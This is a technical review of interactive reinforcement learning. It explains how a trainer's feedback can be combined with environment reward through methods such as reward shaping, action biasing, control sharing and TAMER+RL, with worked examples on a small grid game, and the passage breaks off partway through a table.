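# Combining human feedback on policies with environment reward in interactive reinforcement learning

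## Learning from environment reward and from a human's judgement of actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the environment returns a number, the environment reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. Interactive reinforcement learning adds a person, the trainer, who watches the agent and judges its actions. A judgement of one action in one situation, which may be as simple as "right" or "wrong", is called a label. Both reward and labels help the agent choose actions, but the reward defines the task and usually arrives late, while a label arrives within seconds and may be mistaken. Researchers have combined the two in many ways since the early 2000s, though the most obvious way, adding the trainer's praise to the reward,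 can teach an agent never to finish its task.

### A game with six squares

Researchers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) defines this process by five components: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function T giving the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count.

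A simple example game uses a board with two rows of three squares. The top row has squares A, B and C from left to right, with pits below A and B and the goal below C. The agent starts at A and moves one square at a time. Entering a pit or the goal ends the episode (one run of the game). Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The game is a simplified variant of Frozen Lake, a common test problem. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) describes a version of Frozen Lake in which a vehicle also earns 1 at the goal and nothing anywhere else, including at holes.

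The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, each multiplied by γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the route right, right, down has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Here the true Q-values of the correct moves are 0.81 at A, 0.9 at B and 1 at C, and stepping down from A has a Q-value of 0.

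The agent knows none of this at the start. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, begins with a table of guesses, often all zero, and corrects one entry after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. To choose actions from Q-values, many agents use Boltzmann (or softmax) selection, which gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/τ). A high temperature τ makes the choice nearly random, and a low one makes the agent strongly favour the action with the highest Q-value.

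Suppose α = 0.5 and the agent takes the direct route each time it succeeds. The first success raises the value of stepping down from C to 0.5 and changes nothing else. The second gives the move from B to C a value of 0.225. The opening move, from A to B, stays at zero until the third success, which raises it to 0.101. At a temperature of 1, the agent then chooses that move over the pit 52.5% of the time. An agent moving at random reaches the goal in one episode out of eight, so it takes about two dozen episodes to learn this slight preference for avoiding the pit.

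This difficulty is much greater in real tasks. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that receives a reward only after reaching for, grasping and placing an object. The reward is sparse, because most actions earn nothing, and delayed, because it comes long after the actions that deserve credit for it. Dagenais and David add that improvement often comes too late to be useful, particularly where early mistakes have serious consequences.

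A trainer who sees the agent step down from A can say "wrong" immediately. From that one label, the agent can learn what took three successes to learn from the reward. But people are slower than software, so *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) points out that their feedback always refers to past behaviour. The agent also has to guess whether the feedback is about one state or a whole stretch of behaviour. People's knowledge is uneven too. In Dagenais and David's example, an adviser may be good at recognising holes but poor at recognising goals.

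### Where a human signal can enter

Najar and Chetouani trace how a learning agent turns reward into Q-values, Q-values into a policy, and the policy into an action. A human signal, such as a trainer's praise for moving from A to B, can be added at any of these stages.

If the designer adds praise to the reward, the agent learns from R + H, where H is the number the designer assigns to the praise. Q-learning then treats H like any other reward and passes it back to the actions that led up to the praised one. If the praise instead adjusts the Q-value, it can affect only the praised action. Dorigo and Colombetti did this in 1994 by setting the discount factor to zero, so that feedback on an action was treated as its full value.

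Praise can also affect only the agent's immediate choice of action, by restricting its options or biasing it toward some of them, without changing its learned estimates. In algorithms that adjust a policy's parameters directly, praise can change those parameters to make the praised action more likely. COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, works this way. It interprets feedback as an advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour, because trainers tend to reward improvement. A trainer may praise an action early in training and stop once the agent has improved, so the praise is not a fixed property of the task.

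The last option is to replace the environment reward with the human signal. In TAMER, the agent learns to predict the trainer's approval and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. Reward models fitted to people's comparisons of whole stretches of behaviour also replace the environment reward, but the agent then maximises the predicted reward over the long run.

Two early systems let people influence the agent's reward. Cobot, which Isbell and colleagues described in 2001, was a software agent whose reward function many users created together. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi count it among the first reinforcement learners with people in the loop. In 2006, Thomaz and Breazeal described Sophie's Kitchen, a game in which people train a virtual agent in a kitchen. The game added players' feedback on the agent's past behaviour to the environment's reward. Players could also influence its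 choice of future actions by pointing out an object on the screen, and the agent then tried actions that led to that object.

### Circling for praise

Adding a trainer's judgements to the reward can cause problems even when every judgement is accurate. For example, the trainer of the six-square game might accurately give +1 for each correct move, −0.25 for stepping backwards, and −1 for a fall. The last column of the table shows an alternative bonus, explained below.

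| Move | Environment reward | Trainer's feedback | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | +1 | +1.2 |
| B to C | 0 | +1 | +1.1 |
| C to goal | 1 | +1 | +1.0 |
| C back to B | 0 | −0.25 | −0.8 |
| B into pit | 0 | −1 | +2.0 |

An agent at C that maximises reward plus feedback can finish, for 1 + 1 = 2, or move back and forth between B and C forever. Each round trip from B is worth 1 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.775, and the discounted sum of endless round trips is 0.775 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.08. Stepping back from C is therefore worth −0.25 + 0.9 × 4.08 = 3.42, which is more than finishing, so the agent's best plan is to keep stepping back even though the trainer's feedback favours finishing. The trainer could prevent this with stronger negative feedback for stepping back (anything beyond −0.52 in this game), but would have to know that the loop existed and calculate how much was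 needed.

People can give feedback that rewards a learner for going in circles. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 39 people recruited online were asked to train a school of virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Each dog made a single move, and the participant responded on a continuous scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up each person's responses along a six-move loop that ended where it began. If the total is positive, a learner that maximizes total feedback gains by repeating the loop. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, and the average was +1.20.

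In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days. The dog followed a script in which it improved, behaved perfectly for two days, and walked the loop on the last day. The total feedback for the loop fell to +0.67, but 24 of the 37 people still gave the loop more reward than punishment. Some people seem to have been weaning the dog off rewards, since rewards for correct steps shrank over the days but stayed positive.

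People in the first experiment also judged different things. Seventeen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded a dog for being on the path at all, even when it was walking away from the door. This kind of feedback makes the loops even worse and labels some incorrect moves as correct. Only one person gave feedback suited to a learner that maximises reward.

This evidence has a gap because the dogs in both experiments were scripted, so no participant saw a learner exploit their generosity. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) filled it by having participants teach actual learning algorithms, some of which maximised the feedback and some of which treated it as a signal of correctness. Participants were still biased towards praise. People use praise to tell the learner what is right,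 so an algorithm that treats praise as reward to be maximised misinterprets it.

### The potential-based theorem

Designers' own bonuses go wrong in the same way. In a well-known case from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress toward a goal, and it learned to ride in circles. Reward shaping is the general name for adding a supplementary signal to the environment reward, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it is safe. Assign every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and let the bonus for moving from s to s′ be

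F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding F to the reward does not change which policies are optimal, whatever the potential. In the discounted sum of F along any path, each step's γΦ(s′) term cancels the next step's −Φ(s) term, so only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains after T steps. The first term vanishes as T grows if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In tasks that end, it vanishes if every terminal state has potential zero. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same constant, −Φ(s₀), so the same policies remain optimal.

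The table's last column uses this formula, with a potential equal to minus the number of moves to the goal: −3 at A, −2 at B, −1 at C, and 0 in the goal and the pits. Starting from B, the direct route earns a shaping reward of 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 2, and circling endlessly between B and C earns (1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.81) = 2. The two plans therefore differ only in the goal's own reward. Steps within a cycle can earn positive bonuses, as they do here, but no policy gains an advantage by circling. Bahrpeyma makes this point to correct the claim, sometimes given as a summary of the theorem, that a cycle earns no shaping reward.

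The bottom row shows why ordinary praise cannot satisfy the condition. Falling into the pit from B must also bring a total of 2, so the bonus for the fall is +2.0, the largest in the column, though no reasonable trainer would praise that action. A potential-based bonus depends on where the agent was and where it is now, and its total must be the same over every route, good or bad. A label records the trainer's opinion of the action itself, and it is useful only because it distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

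*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* shows that, apart from positive rescaling, potential-based shaping is the only change to the reward guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the task. Adding praise to the reward in another form may therefore change the optimal policy, though it may be harmless in some tasks. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to fit arbitrary advice into the potential-based form by training a second value function on the advice and using it as the potential. They claimed that this kept the guarantee, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the method can change the optimal policy and that repairing it removed much of its benefit in their tests. Behboudian and colleagues proposed an alternative that leaves the reward alone, applies the advice when the agent chooses an action, and fades its influence to zero.

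The problem has persisted since the early systems. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer runs or a delayed finish. Giving a bonus only once per milestone stops it from accumulating, but it can still change which course of action the agent prefers.

### A current classification, and a term with two meanings

Bahrpeyma's review sorts methods by what they do to the environment reward. Some add to it, and some replace it with a learned or generated substitute. Others redistribute it over the steps of an episode or rescore past experience under a different goal, and some leave it untouched and change another part of the learner. The theorem of Ng and colleagues applies directly only to methods that add to the reward. TAMER counts as replacing the reward. COACH and Advise leave it untouched, and Advise treats labels as Bayesian evidence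 about the best action. None of the human-feedback systems in the review adds praise to the reward as Cobot did, though the review covers only a selection of methods.

Leaving the environment reward unchanged preserves the definition of the task, but a trainer's wrong labels can still lead the agent to take bad actions for as long as it follows them.

Policy shaping, the usual name for part of this last family, has a broad and a narrow sense. Dagenais and David use both within one paragraph, first for every strategy that brings human guidance into reinforcement learning, including reward shaping, and then only for the strategy that acts directly on the policy. Najar and Chetouani call the whole field "shaping" and reserve "policy shaping" for that single strategy. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi define it more narrowly still. If a "bad" label only removes an action from the options, they class the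 method as guided exploration, because it biases the selection of actions and not the policy. From here on, this report uses policy shaping in the narrow sense of using human feedback to change action probabilities directly, without changing the environment reward.

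## TAMER+RL and eight ways to add human approval to reward learning

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tested eight ways of adding a model of human approval to an agent that also learned from environment reward. They tried each method with models of two trainers' approval. Some methods change the reward and some change only the agent's choice of action, so the experiment compared reward shaping with policy shaping on the same human feedback. The combined systems are called TAMER+RL.

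### Predicting the trainer's approval

TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a trainer who watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER records each press as a number h for a state and an action, and fits a function Ĥ(s, a) to predict h. Any regression method works, and later versions use deep neural networks. In the original, Ĥ is a weighted sum of features of the state and action. After each press, the program subtracts the predicted approval from h and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. If the trainer presses nothing, the model doesn't change, because the trainer may have looked away. The agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a).

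A Q-learning agent learns the long-term consequences of an action from later rewards. A TAMER agent relies on the trainer to judge those consequences, since the trainer already has some idea where the action leads. It treats each button press as a judgment of the action's overall quality, so it doesn't need to add up future approval. It also needs little random exploration, because if the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, the action's predicted approval drops below that of some alternative and the agent switches.

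Reaction time complicates this in fast tasks. In mountain car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to climb one. The agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can respond. TAMER divides credit for each press among recent steps, according to the probability that the trainer was reacting to each one. For mountain car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

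People quickly trained agents to behave well with TAMER. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone also tried SARSA(λ), a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next and spreads each correction over recent steps. It reached only about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Nineteen people trained mountain-car agents, which on average beat a well-tuned SARSA(λ) agent for the first five episodes.

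In mountain car, the tuned SARSA(λ) agent had caught up after five episodes, and the TAMER agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than it. In Tetris, most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. Methods that search directly for good policies learn nothing in their first 500 games of Tetris but eventually clear hundreds of thousands of lines. A TAMER agent ignores the environment reward, so it cannot correct a trainer's mistakes or improve beyond what the trainer asks for. Knox and Stone describe human feedback as rich but flawed, and environment reward as poor but flawless. Environment reward is flawless by definition because it determines which behaviour is optimal.

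### The eight combinations

In the 2010 experiments, a person first trained a TAMER agent and left. The finished model Ĥ then guided a SARSA(λ) agent that learned from environment reward. Knox and Stone wanted methods that would work with any algorithm that learns Q-values. They also required the influence of Ĥ to decrease with time or experience, so that the optimal policies would stay the same. They did not retune the learning algorithm for each method.

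In the table, w is a weight that shrinks by 2% after every episode, and c is a constant. Knox and Stone later introduced the four italicized names.

| | Method | Rule | Total reward over 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Reward shaping* | R′ = R + wĤ(s, a) | Better than SARSA(λ) |
| 2 | Extra feature | Add Ĥ(s, a) to the features used to compute Q | Worse |
| 3 | Starting values | Train Q to match cĤ(s, a) before learning begins | Small, inconsistent gain |
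| 4 | *Q augmentation* | Q′ = Q + cĤ(s, a), in choices and in updates | Better |
| 5 | Extra action | Add "do what Ĥ prefers" to the list of actions | Depended on the trainer |
| 6 | *Action biasing* | Choose the action with the highest Q + wĤ(s, a) | Best |
| 7 | *Control sharing* | With probability p, take the action Ĥ prefers | Second best |
| 8 | Potential function | R′ = R + c[φ(s_t) − φ(s_t−1)], with φ(s) = max Ĥ(s, a) | Little effect |

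In control sharing, p starts at 1 and also shrinks by 2% per episode. At that rate, the trainer's influence halves in about 34 episodes and falls to 13% after 100.

When an agent stores its Q-values in a table, the sum Q + cĤ follows exactly the same updates as an ordinary Q-value that started at cĤ. Experience gradually corrects that starting value, so the influence of Ĥ recedes even though Q augmentation keeps c constant. Methods 3 and 4 are therefore equivalent in that setting. They gave different results in mountain car because the agent there estimated Q-values from features.

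### One move under four methods

The six-square game from the previous section shows how the four named methods differ. Suppose the agent has reached the goal twice. Its Q-value for moving from B to C is 0.225, but its Q-values for both moves from A, to B and into the pit, are still zero. The trainer's model gives Ĥ = 0.8 for moving from A to B, −0.9 for stepping into the pit and 0.6 for moving from B to C. The weights w and c are 1, and p is 0.9. The learning rate is still 0.5 and the discount factor is still 0.9. The last column shows the stored Q-value for moving from A to B after the agent has made that move once.

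| Method | Choice at A | Stored Q-value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No human model | Even chance of B or the pit | 0.101 |
| Reward shaping | Even chance of B or the pit | 0.501 |
| Q augmentation | B, by 0.8 to −0.9 | −0.029 |
| Action biasing | B, by 0.8 to −0.9 | 0.101 |
| Control sharing | B, 95% of the time | 0.101 |

Reward shaping does not help the agent make this first choice, because the approval arrives only after the move, as part of the reward. The update becomes 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.9 × 0.225) = 0.501. Most of this value comes from the approval, and later updates will pass it back to the moves that lead to A.

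Q augmentation guides the agent's choice immediately, but it also includes approval in the update. The agent's estimate for the move from A starts at 0 + 0.8 = 0.8, and its estimate for the next move is 0.225 + 0.6 = 0.825. The stored value for the move from A therefore changes by 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.825 − 0.8) = −0.029. As learning continues, this value settles at 0.81 − 0.8 = 0.01, the part of the 0.81 not covered by the trainer's model.

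Action biasing and control sharing influence which action the agent chooses but don't change how it updates its stored values. The stored value of 0.101 is therefore what the agent would have learned from the same move without a trainer.

Action biasing and control sharing differ in how they treat a trainer's mistake. Suppose Ĥ is wrongly 1 point higher for the pit than for B, while the agent's Q-values are already accurate and are 0.81 higher for B. Under action biasing, the agent avoids the pit once w falls below 0.81, which takes 11 episodes. At that point, control sharing would still send the agent into the pit 80% of the time, because it ignores the size of the difference in Q-values.

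### Mountain car in 2010

Knox and Stone tested every method with two of the 19 models that their mountain-car trainers had produced, one from a trainer near the middle of the ranking and one from the best trainer. They tested in at least 30 runs of 500 episodes each. The environment reward was −1 per step, so a score of −100 means the car took about 100 steps to reach the goal.

SARSA(λ) alone did best when Q-values started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where every step gives a reward of −1. The combinations nearly always did better from a pessimistic start of about −120. When Q-values start too high, trying an action can only lower its value. The trainer's model steers the agent towards good actions, so their values soon fall below those of bad actions the agent has not tried. With a pessimistic start, good actions turn out better than expected and their values rise.

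From the pessimistic start, action biasing earned the most reward over the full 500 episodes with both trainers' models, followed by control sharing. Only these two methods earned more total reward than a TAMER agent using the best trainer's model. Reward shaping and Q augmentation also beat SARSA(λ). Knox and Stone then ran SARSA(λ) for 1,000 episodes to test whether longer training would close the gap. Almost all the combinations that had beaten its final performance after 500 episodes still did, so human feedback had done more than speed up learning.

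The extra feature failed with both models. Changing its weight in one state also changes the estimates for every other state, which tends to make this kind of learning unstable. The extra action helped with the best trainer's model and did much worse with the typical one.

Knox and Stone noticed that the successful methods mostly influenced the agent gently and let that influence fade. Three of the four successful methods used a fading weight, and none of the four weakest did. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate the benefit of fading from the benefit of influencing the agent's choices. Knox and Stone also reported each method's results at the best of four to six candidate weights, an advantage a designer facing a new task would not have.

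### What the potential function left out

Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus based on the difference between two states' potentials leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Knox and Stone designed Method 8 to benefit from this, using the highest predicted approval in each state as that state's potential. It was the least influential of the eight methods.

They inferred that human feedback mostly contains information about which action is better in a given state, and little about which states are better than others. This would make the bonus useless. In the six-square game, for example, a trainer who gives +1 to the correct move in every square produces a potential of 1 at A, B and C, so moving between them earns a bonus of 1 − 1 = 0.

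Knox and Stone's other possible explanation is that their trainers had adapted their feedback to the TAMER agents they were teaching, which don't use information about the value of states. People training a different kind of agent might reveal more about which states they prefer.

### Changing choices or changing values

The 2010 study used a single task. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) repeated the mountain-car tests of the four successful methods and added cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. One author trained the cart-pole model. A method counted as fully successful if it beat both SARSA(λ) and the TAMER agent in both total reward and end-of-run performance.

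Action biasing and control sharing met all these criteria on both tasks. Q augmentation met them on cart pole but earned significantly less reward than the first two methods. Reward shaping made no significant difference on cart pole, even at the best weight tested.

The paper also examined how much each method depended on its weight, β, by comparing the methods' worst results, the range of weights that helped, and whether any one weight worked on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, with no clear winner between them, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping. A designer who has to guess the weight is therefore safer with a method that affects only how the agent chooses actions.

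The four methods generally did better the more directly they changed the choice of action, and worse the more they changed the update to the Q-values. Q augmentation, which does both, finished in between. Designers usually add a bonus to the reward to guide exploration, but the bonus does this only indirectly, by distorting the agent's value estimates. Action biasing and control sharing guide exploration directly and let the agent learn accurate values from experience.

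A test from the year before supports this explanation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011), two co-authors trained agents that were also learning from environment reward. They trained each agent for ten episodes, starting after 0, 20 or 60 episodes. Half of the 120 sessions used action biasing and half used reward shaping. Action biasing significantly outperformed SARSA(λ) at all three starting points, though the advantage of the latest start became uncertain after an adjustment for differences in the car's starting positions.

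Reward shaping improved performance while the trainer was present. Then, within 50 episodes of the end of training, performance collapsed, and it took about 100 episodes to recover. By then the agent had passed the predicted approval back through its Q-values many times. A shaped Q-value is the sum of two parts:

Q = Q_R + Q_Ĥ

The first part is the expected future environment reward, and the second is the expected future approval. If the discount factor for approval is zero, Q_Ĥ is simply Ĥ(s, a), the approval for the present action, and the agent chooses as it would under action biasing. Reward shaping and action biasing are two ends of a scale from counting all future approval to counting none. Knox and colleagues concluded that approval needs a lower discount factor than reward. They did not test any values in between, so looking ahead a little might still help.

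Some of the trainers' models were so flawed that an agent following one alone would have circled forever from certain starting positions. Learning from the environment reward made up for this flaw. Action-biasing agents with these models averaged between −99 and −103 per episode, compared with −98 to −104 for agents with sound models.

### A trainer who can step in at any time

A weight that shrinks after every episode works well if the trainer finishes before the agent starts learning from reward, but a trainer who starts at episode 60 would have little influence because the weight would already be small. If the trainer has taught the agent about only part of the task, the model's predictions should also have less influence on the rest of it.

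Knox and colleagues solved this with what they called an eligibility module, and Knox and Stone refined it in 2012. The module uses features that overlap, so that similar states activate many of the same ones. Each feature has a trace, a number between 0 and 1 that records how recently the trainer was teaching while that feature was active. In the 2012 version, the trainer presses a button to start and stop a period of teaching. At every step during that period, each trace rises in proportion to the activity of its feature:

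e_i ← min(1, e_i + a f_i)

Here e_i is the trace, f_i is the feature's activity on a scale from 0 to 1, and a, which was 0.2 in the experiments, sets how fast the trace builds up. At every other step, the module multiplies all the traces by a number slightly below 1. The weight of the trainer's model is then

β = c_s (e · f) / ‖f‖₁

The product e · f multiplies each trace by the activity of its feature and adds up the results. Dividing by ‖f‖₁, the sum of the activities, gives an average trace for the features active now. The constant c_s is the largest possible weight.

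Suppose there are three features and c_s is 100. The trainer teaches for five steps in a state with activities (0.8, 0.2, 0). After one step the traces are (0.16, 0.04, 0), and β in that state is 100 × (0.16 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.2) = 13.6. After five steps the traces are (0.8, 0.2, 0), and β is 68. With these same traces, β is only 4 in a state with activities (0, 0.2, 0.8), where the trainer has taught almost nothing.

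At each step, an action-biasing agent computes β for every available action and takes the action with the highest Q + βĤ. It then updates its Q-values from the environment reward alone. If the trainer is teaching, it also updates Ĥ and the traces. Control sharing uses β as the probability of following the trainer's model, so it needs one β per state, and its traces ignore actions.

The build-up is gradual because a trainer who joins late wants to see the agent respond but also wants to keep the good parts of what it has already learned. If the human model took over immediately, the trainer could not judge the existing policy. Control sharing can also make the agent's behaviour erratic and hard to judge, because it switches abruptly between two policies.

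Teaching helped most when it started at the beginning. In the 2012 experiments, the trainer started teaching either in the first episode or after the agent had learned alone, for 20 episodes in mountain car and 25 in cart pole. Both methods outperformed SARSA(λ) in every condition. The weakest result was for control sharing with late teaching on cart pole, where the agent still earned almost twice the reward of SARSA(λ).

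Knox and Stone also asked whether a trainer who joins late should discard what the agent had learned and start again. They compared the groups over equal numbers of episodes, counting from the start of teaching. Agents with earlier experience did better in three of the four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, although they had received fewer episodes of teaching.

This evidence is limited because the study had only three runs for each condition and 12 for each task, all with one of the authors as the trainer. It had so few because each run needed a new training session, which took about 8 minutes on mountain car and 15 on cart pole, since the feedback depended on what that particular agent did. Knox and Stone acknowledge that the sample is too small for statistical significance, yet they call the benefit of earlier experience conclusive, which is too strong for groups of three.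 The 2011 sessions provide better support for action biasing, but only on mountain car, and again with trainers who knew how the system worked.

### Letting the reward decide in the end

Once the weight in action biasing reaches zero, the trainer affects the agent only through the experience the agent has already gathered. The Q-values have reflected environment reward throughout, so if the agent keeps exploring and learning, it should reach the policy it would eventually have found without the trainer. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) based policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the fading method from the previous section, on this argument in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. In PIES, advice influences the agent's choices through a second set of values, which estimate the long-run worth of following it.

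When the researchers tested PIES on a grid of four squares with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal, the agent still learned the optimal policy. With good advice, PIES learned faster than SARSA on a larger grid and on cart pole. Unlike action biasing, PIES adds up future advice, which Knox's results suggest is risky with human approval. But it keeps that sum out of the Q-values, and the advice in these tests came from fixed rules, so the experiments do not show how PIES would work with a generous human trainer.

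Fading guarantees the eventual outcome but doesn't determine how long the agent should use the advice. On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues got the best results by fading good advice over 50 episodes and bad advice over 5. To choose between these periods, a designer has to know in advance whether the advice is good.

Several researchers have tried to let the agent determine the weight itself. In 2011, Sridharan set it according to how often the Q-values and the trainer's model favoured the same action. But early Q-values contain little information, so agreement may be low when a trainer could help most.

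Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, had the agent choose before each episode whether to follow the advice or its own Q-values, based on the rewards each had earned. Choosing whichever had the better average so far, while occasionally trying the other, failed on a grid where the goal was worth 100 and the advice led to an easier exit worth 5. The advice earned reward immediately, while the agent's own policy needed practice before it could do better, so the agent kept taking the easier exit.

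The solution was to estimate how much reward each option would yield after further practice, assuming that performance does not get worse with experience. Agents that did this found the larger reward. They also learned faster with good advice and recovered from advice that pointed away from the goal. The advisers were programmed rules and trained agents, though, and the method has not yet been tested with a person whose advice changes during training.

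### Choosing among the methods during learning

In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) let the agent choose among reward shaping, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one at random, with methods that have earned more environment reward more likely to be picked. Afterwards it updates its estimate for the method it used and for any others that would probably have chosen the same actions.

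Ten volunteers trained agents on a small version of Pac-Man, with five runs each. The adaptive agent did best, and it picked action biasing most often. Among the four separate methods, action biasing and control sharing generally did better than reward shaping and Q augmentation, as Knox and Stone had found. On cart pole, which the volunteers found harder to judge, each method was only slightly better than learning without a trainer. Advice given early in training helped more than the same kind of advice given late or spread throughout.

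An exception appeared when the researchers used simulated trainers and varied their consistency (C), the probability that a piece of advice is correct. On cart pole, with advice at every step and a consistency of 0.5, which made the advice pure noise, all four methods did worse than ordinary Q-learning, and control sharing never settled on a policy. At 0.51, reward shaping was already slightly better than Q-learning. Yu and colleagues concluded that action biasing and control sharing do far worse than the other two methods when advice is often wrong, because errors directly affect the agent's behaviour.

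The slow fading in this experiment probably made the damage worse. The weight fell to zero over the full 2,000 episodes, so random advice still had half its original weight at the midpoint. Even a few errors badly impaired reward shaping and Q augmentation when the researchers made each piece of advice count ten times as much.

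## Learning from practice and critique in a strategy game

The first TAMER+RL trainers judged one car as it moved, but a trainer can't keep up when several characters are fighting at once in a fast game. *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice* (Judah, Roy and colleagues, 2010) therefore lets the trainer pause the game. The agent alternates between critique and practice. In the critique stage, the trainer watches the current policy play, scrolls back and forth through the episode, and labels actions as good or bad, including actions the agent did not take. In the practice stage, the agent plays alone, then chooses a new policy using all its experience and all the labels so far.

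### One objective for both signals

The policy has a list of parameters, θ. It describes each action in each state by a list of features f(s, a) and gives the action a probability proportional to e^(f(s, a)·θ), so θ sets how much each feature counts. The agent looks for the θ that maximises

J = λU(θ, T) − (1 − λ)L(θ, C)

Here T is the set of recorded practice episodes and C is the set of labels. U estimates the total environment reward the policy would earn, and L measures how much the policy disagrees with the labels. The agent learns from reward alone when λ = 1 and from labels alone when λ = 0. Action biasing keeps the trainer's model and the Q-values separate until the agent picks an action, whereas this objective uses both signals to train a single policy.

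The agent compares many values of θ while it searches, and it cannot play new episodes for each one. It reuses old episodes instead, with a method that Peshkin and Shelton (2002), in *Learning from Scarce Experience*, had developed. Each old episode j has a total reward R_j and gets a weight w_j, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The estimate is the weighted average

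U = Σ w_j R_j / Σ w_j

An episode's probability depends on the agent's choices and on how the environment responds. The environment's part is the same under both policies, so it cancels, and the agent does not need to know how the environment works.

Suppose an agent moving at random in the six-square game has played two episodes. It stepped from A into the pit in the first, for a reward of 0, and went right, right and down to the goal in the second, for a reward of 1. These episodes had probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. A new policy goes right from A with probability 0.8, right from B with probability 0.5 and down from C with probability 0.75, so it would produce the same episodes with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3. The weights are 0.2 ÷ 1/2 = 0.4 and 0.3 ÷ 1/12 = 3.6, and U is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9.

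If the agent divided by the number of episodes instead, it would get 1.8, though no policy can earn more than 1 in this game. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the estimate more stable but also biases it, as Peshkin and Shelton note. Judah and colleagues mistakenly call their estimate unbiased. Two episodes are far too few for either method. If the new policy splits its remaining probability at B equally between going back and falling, it actually reaches the goal only 44% of the time.

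### What a few labels imply about every action

The labels are harder to interpret because several actions may be equally good. Judah and colleagues assume that in each state the trainer considers some set of actions, O, equally good and better than all the others. An agent that knew O would only have to make it likely that it chose an action from O, no matter which one. They call this problem any-label learning.

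Trainers rarely label the whole set. Often they label the agent's action as bad and one alternative as good, even if three other alternatives would have worked. An agent that assumed O contained only the actions labelled good would try to avoid those three, and might struggle to find a policy that did. The researchers instead give every action a probability of belonging to O. The probability is 1 − ε₊ for an action labelled good, ε₋ for an action labelled bad, and δ for an unlabelled one. The two ε values are the trainer's error rates.

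Let π₊ be the total probability that the policy gives to the actions labelled good, and π₋ the total for those labelled bad. The unlabelled actions share the remaining 1 − π₊ − π₋. The expected probability of choosing a member of O is then

(1 − ε₊)π₊ + ε₋π₋ + δ(1 − π₊ − π₋) = δ + (1 − ε₊ − δ)π₊ + (ε₋ − δ)π₋

L is the negative sum of the logarithms of this quantity over all critiqued states. The formula saves a lot of computation, because with ten actions the agent would otherwise have to sum over 1,024 possible sets O.

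In their experiments, Judah and colleagues set both error rates to 0 and δ to 0.5. The expression becomes ½(1 + π₊ − π₋), so for M critiqued states

L = −Σ log(1 + π₊ − π₋) + M log 2

This special case is missing its minus sign in the paper, so an agent that minimised the printed version would learn to prefer the actions labelled bad.

Suppose a soldier has ten possible actions, one labelled good and one labelled bad. The table shows the loss for this state under three policies. The last column shows the loss when δ is 0, which amounts to treating the good labels as complete.

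| Policy | π₊ | π₋ | Loss, δ = 0.5 | Loss, δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.05 | 2.30 |
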